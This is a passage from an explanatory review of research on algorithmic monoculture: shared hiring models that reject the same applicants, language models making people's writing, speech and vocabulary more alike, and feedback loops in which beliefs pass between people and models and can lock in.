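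Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Sharing an algorithm can still help. In the example, if both firms used an algorithm that ranked the outstanding candidate first 80 per cent of the time and second 10 per cent of the time, the chance that one of them hires her would rise to 90 per cent.

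Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved a limit on how bad the trap can be (*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). When each firm chooses the ranking that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The loss in the example is much smaller, since 86 per cent is about 95 per cent of the best possible 90.

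The guarantee holds for any number of firms, but only if each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. A systematic bias against some applicants can break this condition, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows. The guarantee also covers only the value of the people hired, so it does not protect an applicant whom every firm rejects.

### Different models with the same mistakes

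Using different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, which covered 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

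Kim and colleagues then used 20 models to score 60 resumes for 30 jobs. In their simulated market, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because they would all interview the same quarter.

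Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful rejection. It does show that when firms choose among existing models, applicants get far fewer independent chances than the number of firms suggests.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, linked this agreement to the later stages of training. They tested ten fairly small open models, each before and after those stages, on invented applicants for 76 occupations. Each model chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time.

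Later training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. The rate would have been about 1 per cent if each model had favoured one applicant at random, and about 50 per cent if all the models had agreed. Most of the increase came because the models agreed more about qualifications. The measured match between applicant and job explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in the models' choices after later training, up from 9.3 per cent.

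The models also became less likely to choose older applicants, by 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten. Exclusion rates were 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones. For one model family with published intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the extra age bias to training on example answers. That stage also most improved the choice of qualified applicants.

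Human employers discriminate less uniformly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American firms by Kline and colleagues in which 21 per cent of the firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next firm's model has the same bias.

### Rejections that leave no evidence

An employer that wrongly rejects someone can learn of its mistake if that person succeeds elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 capable people return to work after a long career break and apply to the ten employers with independent 20 per cent error rates. Almost all of them would get at least one offer. If the employers pooled their records, they could see that many people rejected by some of them were doing well at others.

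If the employers share a model that wrongly rejects the same 200 people every time, pooling the records does not help them find the mistake. No employer has seen any of those 200 at work, and the other 800 may differ from them in whatever way led to the mistake. The records also contain 2,000 rejections that look like the separate judgements of ten employers, although one model made them all. A vendor that retrained on those decisions would seem to have more evidence that the rejections were right.

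A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, when employers share a model, no one in the market learns how the applicants they all rejected would have performed. Employers could find out by hiring a few rejected applicants at random. An employer using a model with different errors would also provide evidence, because it would hire some of the people the others rejected. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues did not retrain any models on the decisions, so they support the first half of this loop, but the second half is still an inference.

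### Reasons to share a model anyway

Independent decisions have little value if they come from poor judgement. Ten employers who tossed coins would rarely all reject the same person, but they would hire badly. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, firms were best at hiring the top-rated applicants when they used the newest models from several companies, even though these models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Among the language-model options, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

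Sharing a model can also benefit applicants. When each firm in the simulation had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more if all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose from several offers, and the firms they turned down hired someone else. Since the number of jobs was fixed, sharing a model affected who was hired more than how many people were hired.

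Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely with a shared model. This helps people who can send only a few applications, but makes persistence less useful to someone the model has wrongly rejected.

Institutions also share models because many could not afford to build a good one themselves, and improvements to a shared model reach all its users. A shared model may be easier to audit, because inspectors can test one system instead of hundreds and a single correction can reach every institution. This advantage is smaller if the vendor adapts the model for each client, and any mistake in a correction will spread just as widely.

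Audits would have to change to detect monoculture. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that few researchers have studied correlations between different firms' tools. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure these correlations with a standard test, and suggest that firms train models on their own example answers instead of the same public datasets. A regulator could start by sending the same invented resumes to every employer's system and counting those that every system rejects.

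## Whether people who write with AI write and think more alike

Different language models' answers to the same request tend to be more alike than different people's answers. But a person who writes with a model can ignore its suggestions. Whether human writing becomes more alike too depends on how much of the models' output people keep, and on whether it affects what they write and say without a model.

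Many studies cannot separate a change in the text people produce with AI from a change in the people themselves. If half of a company's staff let one model write their emails, the emails will become more alike even if nobody's own way of writing has changed, and the effect will end if the staff stop using the model. If they also start using the model's phrases in conversation, their own habits have changed too.

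### How researchers measure similarity

Most experiments compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of texts. The usual score is the cosine similarity,

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|).

Here A · B means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. |A| is the length of list A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists can contain thousands of numbers, but suppose two reviews of a film have the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and a recipe has (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the two reviews score 24/25, or 0.96, and the first review and the recipe score 15/25, or 0.60.

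A similarity score reflects subject and format as well as ideas, and it can be wrong about meaning. Juzek (2026) found in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that one program gave the English verb "emphasize" and its Dutch translation "beklemtonen" a score of only 0.47, but gave "emphasize" and a Dutch verb meaning "finish" 0.65. Scores from different programs are also not comparable, so the useful evidence is a difference in scores between two groups who did the same task.

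Some researchers instead score how complex each text is and measure how widely the scores vary. If five writers score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 before a model edits their work and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 afterwards, the average stays at 5 but the variance falls from 8 to 2. This measure doesn't capture meaning, so five texts could get the same score while arguing for five different things.

Counting particular words can reveal small changes across millions of texts. But events in the news can make a word more common, and wider use of a rare word does not necessarily make a group's vocabulary less varied.

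Similarity is also a property of a group, so researchers can miss it if they look at texts one at a time. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing one AI text with one human text. An AI text may have a richer vocabulary than a human one, but a thousand AI texts may all share that same vocabulary.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of getting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of getting up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had been offered help.

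Stories by people who could ask an AI for five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book. The writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

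The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers were offered one idea, and 0.72 points higher when they were offered five, than when people worked alone. The scores of people working alone covered a range of 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical of their stories.

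Both results are possible because the judges rated stories one at a time. Suppose ten people working alone would write stories with ten different plots, each scoring 5 out of 10. A model offers them three plots that lead to stories scoring 6. If everyone uses one of them, every story improves, but the collection has three plots instead of ten. A judge who reads only a few of the stories may not notice the repetition. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off, much like the two firms that adopt the same hiring algorithm.

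The writers seem to have stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5 per cent more similar to those ideas than the stories of people working alone were to randomly chosen AI ideas on the same topic. Because Doshi and Hauser assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence of influence in one direction, from the model to what people produce while they have access to it. Doshi and Hauser did not test whether it also affected the stories people wrote later.

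MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* reports the same pattern in further experiments by the two researchers and their colleagues, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

A model can also push people towards one group's way of writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o for the next few words.

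The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same subject was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The significance tests overstate how certain these results are, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when the same 118 people wrote them all.

Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians and Americans who had AI suggestions with people from the other country who wrote without them, to see which group's writing moved further toward the other's. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

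The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi, and none did without them, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups. The suggestions seem to have changed participants' descriptions more than their choices. For example, Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who wrote with AI tended to write more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

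AI also made it harder to tell whether an Indian or an American had written the leave emails, even though these contained few cultural references. Software correctly classified 83 per cent of emails written without AI and 60 per cent of those written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55 per cent of the time in both cases. Corrected grammar is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the AI's suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

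The experiment also shows the problem with judging texts one at a time. The suggestions made the vocabulary of the average Indian text more varied, raising its proportion of different words to the American level, but the texts as a group became more alike.

Much of this convergence could come from text the model wrote. Accepted suggestions made up 53 per cent of the average text by Indian writers and 42 per cent of the average text by American writers. Agarwal and colleagues compared whole texts, so they could not tell whether people also changed the parts they typed themselves.

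### Thirty days after using ChatGPT

Taking the model away is a stronger test of whether people change. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students two creative tasks a day for a week. The students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and suggested features for a company's product. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and 31 students used ChatGPT on the five days between.

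The ChatGPT group generally did better than the other group while they had the model, but no better on the seventh day. At the start, the two groups' answers were about equally varied. The ChatGPT group's answers became more alike while the students used the model, and they were still more alike than the other group's 30 days after the experiment ended, when both groups listed uses for a sponge. The average similarity was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other.

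This is rare evidence that using a model can change the ideas people have without it, but it is weak because it rests on one object and 61 students. The final task was part of a follow-up survey, so students who were used to ChatGPT might have kept using it, or used it for the survey itself. The preprint's tables are also inconsistent about whether the groups differed in novelty at 30 days. A larger study would need to repeat the result, ideally with a supervised final test.

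### What the experiments show together

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. On average, AI use made people's work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the group without AI about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect. The effect held up in several checks, and publication bias did not explain it.

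The effect was stronger when the task limited what the ideas could be about, and weaker in open tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different ideas. This supports a common objection to the experiments, which is that researchers give everyone the same instructions and often the same model, whereas people outside the laboratory choose their own subjects and bring their own notes, memories and reasons for writing. For example, a person who asks for help with her grandmother's eulogy will give the model personal details that other users could not.

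According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small reduction in the diversity of ideas in quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not assign at random. They liken the effect to fixation, a long-studied tendency for people who have seen an example to produce ideas close to it.

An effect that is small in an experiment can also be large in a population. Suppose people working alone choose among 1,000 equally likely plots, and people using a model choose among 200. Ten writers would produce an average of about 10 different plots in either case. A thousand writers would produce about 632 different plots alone but only about 199 with the model. Most experiments are too small to detect such a limit on the number of plots, or to show whether the limit in real use is closer to 200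 or to 200,000.

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that some uses of AI could widen the search for ideas even when they homogenise knowledge, because standard descriptions of different fields are easier to combine. The effect would depend on how actively people engage with the model, and the paper doesn't measure it.

Seeing more AI suggestions may not be enough to make people's writing more varied. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could see five AI ideas produced stories almost as alike as those by writers who could see only one. Users might do better by writing down their own ideas before consulting a model, or by asking it for many answers and choosing an unusual one, but neither approach was part of that experiment.

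### What changes when a model rewrites a text

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to polish it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, an analysis of more than 880,000 texts that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

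They report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. The change depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, the variance halved, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. When it corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, but this increase was reliable on only one of two statistical checks. The study also tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and newer models may edit differently.

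The models did all the rewriting in this experiment, so nobody's habits could change. It shows what would happen to a collection of texts if the writers accepted every edit. Real users may reject some edits or ask for a particular tone, which would preserve more variety.

The rewritten texts also revealed less about their authors. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess an author's age group, personality, politics and other characteristics, using texts from people whose traits were known. After rewriting, the software's score fell by an average of six percentage points, and it became more likely to label authors as older, male and Democratic.

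Some of that fall may have occurred because the software had learned only from the original texts. Software trained on rewritten texts might find other clues, although Agarwal and colleagues' classifier did worse even when they trained it on texts written with AI. Losing such clues could protect people from profiling, but it could also hide useful ones, such as changes in grammar that may be early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

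Sourati and colleagues concluded that the models changed style but kept the meaning, because 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the originals. Jaques (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using student-style essays collected in 2021. The models changed the essays' meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar.

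Two texts can have a high similarity score and still differ in meaning. In Doshi and Hauser's study, which also used OpenAI's embeddings, stories and AI ideas their writers had never seen had an average score of 0.83 because they shared a topic. A score of 0.95 is well above that, but a text could still reach it after losing a "not" or a "perhaps". Jaques also found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Such a change could matter a great deal to a reader but have little effect on a score that mostly reflects the topic.

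### Stories, abstracts and local news since 2018

Sourati and colleagues examined whether published writing had become more uniform, using three collections that began in January 2018: 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 computer-science abstracts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, an American network of local news sites. The Patch articles ended in November 2023 and the others a year later.

The monthly variance of complexity fell after ChatGPT's release in all three. In the abstracts, it had already been falling and then fell faster. In the Patch articles, it had been rising slightly, but it dropped immediately after the release and kept falling.

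They also tested whether past variance and the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI together predicted later variance better than past variance alone. They did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used lags of up to 20 months, although the data covered only 24 months after ChatGPT's release, and it had to estimate about 40 numbers from 63 usable months. Other changes, such as a change in who posts stories on Reddit, could also have affected both the AI share and the variance.

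Even if AI caused the whole decline, the people writing without it may not have changed. Suppose human texts have a variance of 1, AI texts have a variance of 0.5, and the two have the same average complexity. If AI texts go from none to 20 per cent of the collection, its variance falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, a 10 per cent drop with no change in the human texts. Sourati and colleagues suggest that journalists might also imitate AI writing they have read, but they do not test this with their data. A better test would follow the same authors over time and separate those who use AI from those who do not.

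### AI-favoured words in 34 languages

Juzek looked for changes in news writing beyond English. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each of 34 languages, then compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, their use rose by an average of 15.1 per cent, while the use of comparison words, which the model had used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5 per cent. Use of the AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages, including English, where the increase was 25.5 per cent. It fell in eight, with drops of 33 per cent in Persian and 30 per cent in Japanese. Counting the 50 most overused words instead of 20 reduced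 the average rise to 9.9 per cent.

The model overused words for similar ideas in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among its most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. This could push many languages in the same direction, but Juzek does not claim that they have become more alike overall. The overused words also vary between companies' models. GPT's ranking of words was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but much less like that of Google's Gemini.

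These results cannot show whether journalists picked up the words or models wrote the articles. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources, so the mix of websites may also have changed. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022, so Juzek treats the link with AI as a correlation.

### Podcasts and the rise and fall of "delve"

Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people have changed, because nobody can paste a model's words into an unscripted conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-style words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in the papers. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, perhaps with a model's help.

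Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. A later revision covers 824,634 episodes, up to April 2026, that software classified as spontaneous conversation. They compared how often speakers used each word that ChatGPT favours with how often they used a weighted mix of words it neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that use of the mix followed the same trend as use of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release.

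Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, and 13 of those increases were unlikely to be due to chance. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates. The rise in "delve" was 32 per cent in education podcasts and 31 per cent in business podcasts, but only 9 per cent in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

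This is good evidence of one-way influence, though hosts may have learned the words from colleagues or articles rather than from ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that speech has become less varied. Words that ChatGPT rarely uses did not become less common, so speakers seem to have picked up the words it uses often without giving up others.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, as people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and then fell. In the latest six months of data, it was 35 per cent below the predicted level across all kinds of podcasts, with a plausible range of 7 to 57 per cent. This suggests that people now avoid the word, since its use would probably have returned to about its old level if they had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT. But newer GPT models also tend to remove "delve" from texts they edit, so people may read it less often than they did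 before 2022.

A backlash like this makes AI's influence harder to measure. A researcher who tracked only "delve" would conclude that the influence had ended, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. AI also influences people when they avoid a word because it sounds like AI. The backlash could be unfair to people who have always used such words, and Yakura and colleagues warn of a new stigma for non-native speakers who rely on models to write formal English.

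An experiment with 496 people tested how a chatbot's words might spread. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

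Because Yakura and colleagues chose the chatbot's words at random, the experiment shows that those words caused the difference. Everything happened in one session, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. People also copy each other's words in conversation to a similar degree. But one model can talk to millions of people and use the same words unusually often with all of them, which may be new.

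### Earlier technologies that standardised language

Printing, schools, dictionaries and newspaper style guides made writing more uniform long before language models, and few people would want to give them up. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, accept that a standard language can help people work together and can reduce bias against those who speak a non-standard dialect.

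One view is that language models differ from schools and books because a model can produce the finished argument, whereas a school or a book teaches a way of reasoning that each person has to absorb and adapt. A few models also serve hundreds of millions of people. This is a plausible reason to expect models to have a larger effect on how alike people write and think, but it doesn't measure that effect.

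The experiments mostly compare writing with AI to writing with no help. Comparing AI with a human editor, a style guide or a search engine would be a fairer test of whether its effects are new. If a newspaper's editors already make its articles as uniform as a model would, replacing the editors with the model changes little within that newspaper. It could still make different newspapers more alike if they all chose the same model.

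### Whether the changes have reached later models

None of these studies shows a closed loop, because none trained a model on writing or speech that AI had changed. Sourati and colleagues predict in both their papers that AI-influenced text will make later models more uniform, but do not test this prediction.

If AI is changing people's own language, the feedback loop could be hard to avoid. Developers can try to limit model collapse by adding fresh human text, but Yakura and colleagues point out that such text is no longer independent of the models. A detector of AI-generated text could not solve this problem, because a person did say or write the words.

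Training models on people's writing could also weaken a pattern. If people avoid "delve" and developers train on what they write, the next model may use the word less. Newer GPT models do use it less, but Yakura and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI reacting to the word's reputation, not to a change in the training text.

For a direct test, researchers could train one small model on unscripted podcast episodes from before November 2022 and another on later ones, matched by subject and speaker, and see whether the second model uses "meticulous" more often. They would also need to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT, as Yakura and colleagues did for speech.

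## Beliefs that pass from people to models and back

People can pick up words such as "delve" from a chatbot without changing their beliefs. For beliefs to form a closed loop, people's views have to shape a model, the model has to change people's views, and the changed views have to shape a later model. Experiments have tested the first two steps, and researchers have studied the third using mathematical models, simulations and an analysis of chatbot conversations.

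### Sad faces and a slightly biased model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

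Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of new sets of faces as "more sad". To find out why the bias had grown, they also trained the model on three other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Bias towards "more sad" in the labels | Bias in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with a few switched | 3 points | 3 points |
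| Participants' answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight tilt | 3 points | 50 points |

The participants were right only 63 per cent of the time, so their answers were hard to predict from the faces. When a model cannot predict labels from the pictures, it will match the most labels by always giving the more common one. If 53 per cent of random labels are "more sad", always giving that answer will match 53 per cent of them, while giving it 53 per cent of the time will match only about 50 per cent. The image tagger that labelled every ambiguous picture "nurse" exaggerated the majority in the same way.

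Another 50 people then did the task and could change each answer after seeing the model's. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

Their first answers also shifted towards "more sad", from 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the model to 56.3 per cent while working with it, reaching 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answers for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

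Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the model. A second group saw the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers, and its judgements did not change significantly.

The model may have had more influence because it was more biased than the people, or because participants trusted an AI more. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot misled some participants about the source of the answers. Those shown the model's answers labelled as a person's reached 55.3 per cent in the last block, and those shown human answers labelled as an AI's reached 54.6 per cent. Both the answers and the label therefore seem to matter.

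In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had about equal influence.

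Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent, with no such rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

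These experiments show influence passing from people to a model and then to other people, but they do not show a closed loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the changed judgements. They also leave open how long the bias lasts. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* concludes from a simulated medical task that people can keep making a biased system's errors after they stop using it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that working with generative AI can reverse stereotypes as well as amplify them.

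### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

Unlike questions about sad faces or moving dots, many political questions have no correct answer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

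People writing with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in any given sentence. Those with an assistant still wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

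Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

The assistants shifted the views expressed in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the views the writers reported in the survey by about 0.2. A later model trained on such posts would therefore learn from text that overstated how much the writers had changed their minds.

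A follow-up with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, compared an assistant's suggestions with the same arguments shown as ordinary text. The suggestions shifted attitudes more, which implies that part of the effect comes from incorporating an argument into one's own writing. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

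The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it covered issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. People with the biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, and those who accepted none of its suggestions also moved toward its position.

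One explanation is that suggestions limit which ideas a writer considers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would see. The study did not test this explanation with a causal design.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of data on repeated exposure to AI, found that many reported beliefs did not move at all, while a smaller number moved strongly. An average can hide this pattern, because an average shift of half a point can mean that everyone moved half a point, or that one person in four moved two points and the rest did not move.

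All of this influence runs in one direction, and the writing experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. An ordinary chatbot may influence people less on such questions. But people also see AI text when they are only looking something up, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports experimental evidence that it influences them there too.

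### How the same evidence gets counted repeatedly

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such influence could eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population. Lock-in means that a belief, value or practice becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, even with good evidence against it.

Suppose a man thinks a herbal remedy cured his cold and tells a chatbot so. The developer trains the next version partly on conversations like his. When he asks the new version about the remedy, it replies that the remedy seems to work. He takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer partly reflects his own view. He expresses that greater confidence in his next conversation, and the developer trains on that too.

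In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical version, one model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of patients a treatment helps. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error. Her private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her combined belief also includes the model's last report, weighted by its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so an estimate based on ten independent measurements is ten times as precise as one based on a single measurement.

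A listener multiplies the precision that a speaker reports by a number called trust. At a trust of 1, the listener accepts the reported precision in full. At 0.1, she treats ten measurements' worth of evidence as one. Qiu and colleagues call the model's trust in each person λ₁ and each person's trust in the model λ₂. The first represents how strongly preference training pulls the model towards users' views.

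The threshold comes from following some evidence once round the loop. If each person reports a belief worth q measurements, the model counts λ₁q from each of them, or (N − 1)λ₁q in total. Each person then multiplies that total by λ₂, so she adds (N − 1)λ₁λ₂q to her own evidence. The old evidence therefore grows with every trip if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one model, N is 101. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any mutual trust above 0.1 is enough for lock-in.

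The next table applies these rules to 100 people and a model that makes no measurements of its own. The last two columns give each person's confidence as the number of independent measurements that would justify it.

| Round | Measurements by all 100 people | Confidence with trust of 0.05 | Confidence with trust of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 906 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 26 | about 932,000 |

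Each trip multiplies the old evidence by four when trust is 0.2, but each person still makes only one new measurement per round. By round 20, a new measurement counts for about one part in a million. Each trip shrinks the old evidence to a quarter when trust is 0.05, so new measurements keep their influence and beliefs approach the truth. Qiu and colleagues saw the same split in simulations, where beliefs converged on the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9 and all 15 runs converged on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

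In the theorem as printed, the private estimate fails to reach the truth. This is a slip, because that estimate is an average of independent measurements and so by definition always approaches the truth. The theorem makes sense only if it is about the combined belief, as the proof is.

"False" here means only that the belief never becomes exactly right. When trust is 0.2, as in the example, the final belief depends almost entirely on the first few rounds. Those rounds include several hundred measurements, so the belief would typically be as accurate as an average of roughly 300 measurements. People would be far too confident in a belief that was close to the truth. The result would be worse if the early evidence misled everyone in the same way, because better evidence would arrive too late to change the belief much.

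### What the threshold assumes

The formula makes lock-in almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users only if the model's trust in each person stays the same as the number of users, N, grows. If the model averages its users' views instead of adding up their evidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1). The threshold then becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if people treat the model's evidence as stronger than reported. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group.

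Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in still occurs when trust varies between people and changes slowly over time, as long as total trust stays above the threshold by some fixed margin. The proof does not cover cases where people find a serious mistake and abruptly stop trusting the model.

In the basic model, people have no contact with each other. Adding contact would make lock-in easier, because evidence would have more routes back to where it started. The general version of the theorem doesn't require an AI model. Eleven people who talk to each other, each trusting the other ten at more than 0.1, would also lock in. Yet people eventually gave up the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Either real people discount repetition more than the theory allows, or they change whom they trust when the evidence turns against a belief.

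In the theory, people never check the AI model's claims. After enough rounds, someone's private average would be more accurate than her combined belief, but she has no way to notice this or act on it. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking among the forces that could prevent lock-in, along with abilities that a model acquires from sources other than people. For example, a model that learns mathematics from a proof-checking program gets evidence unaffected by its users' opinions.

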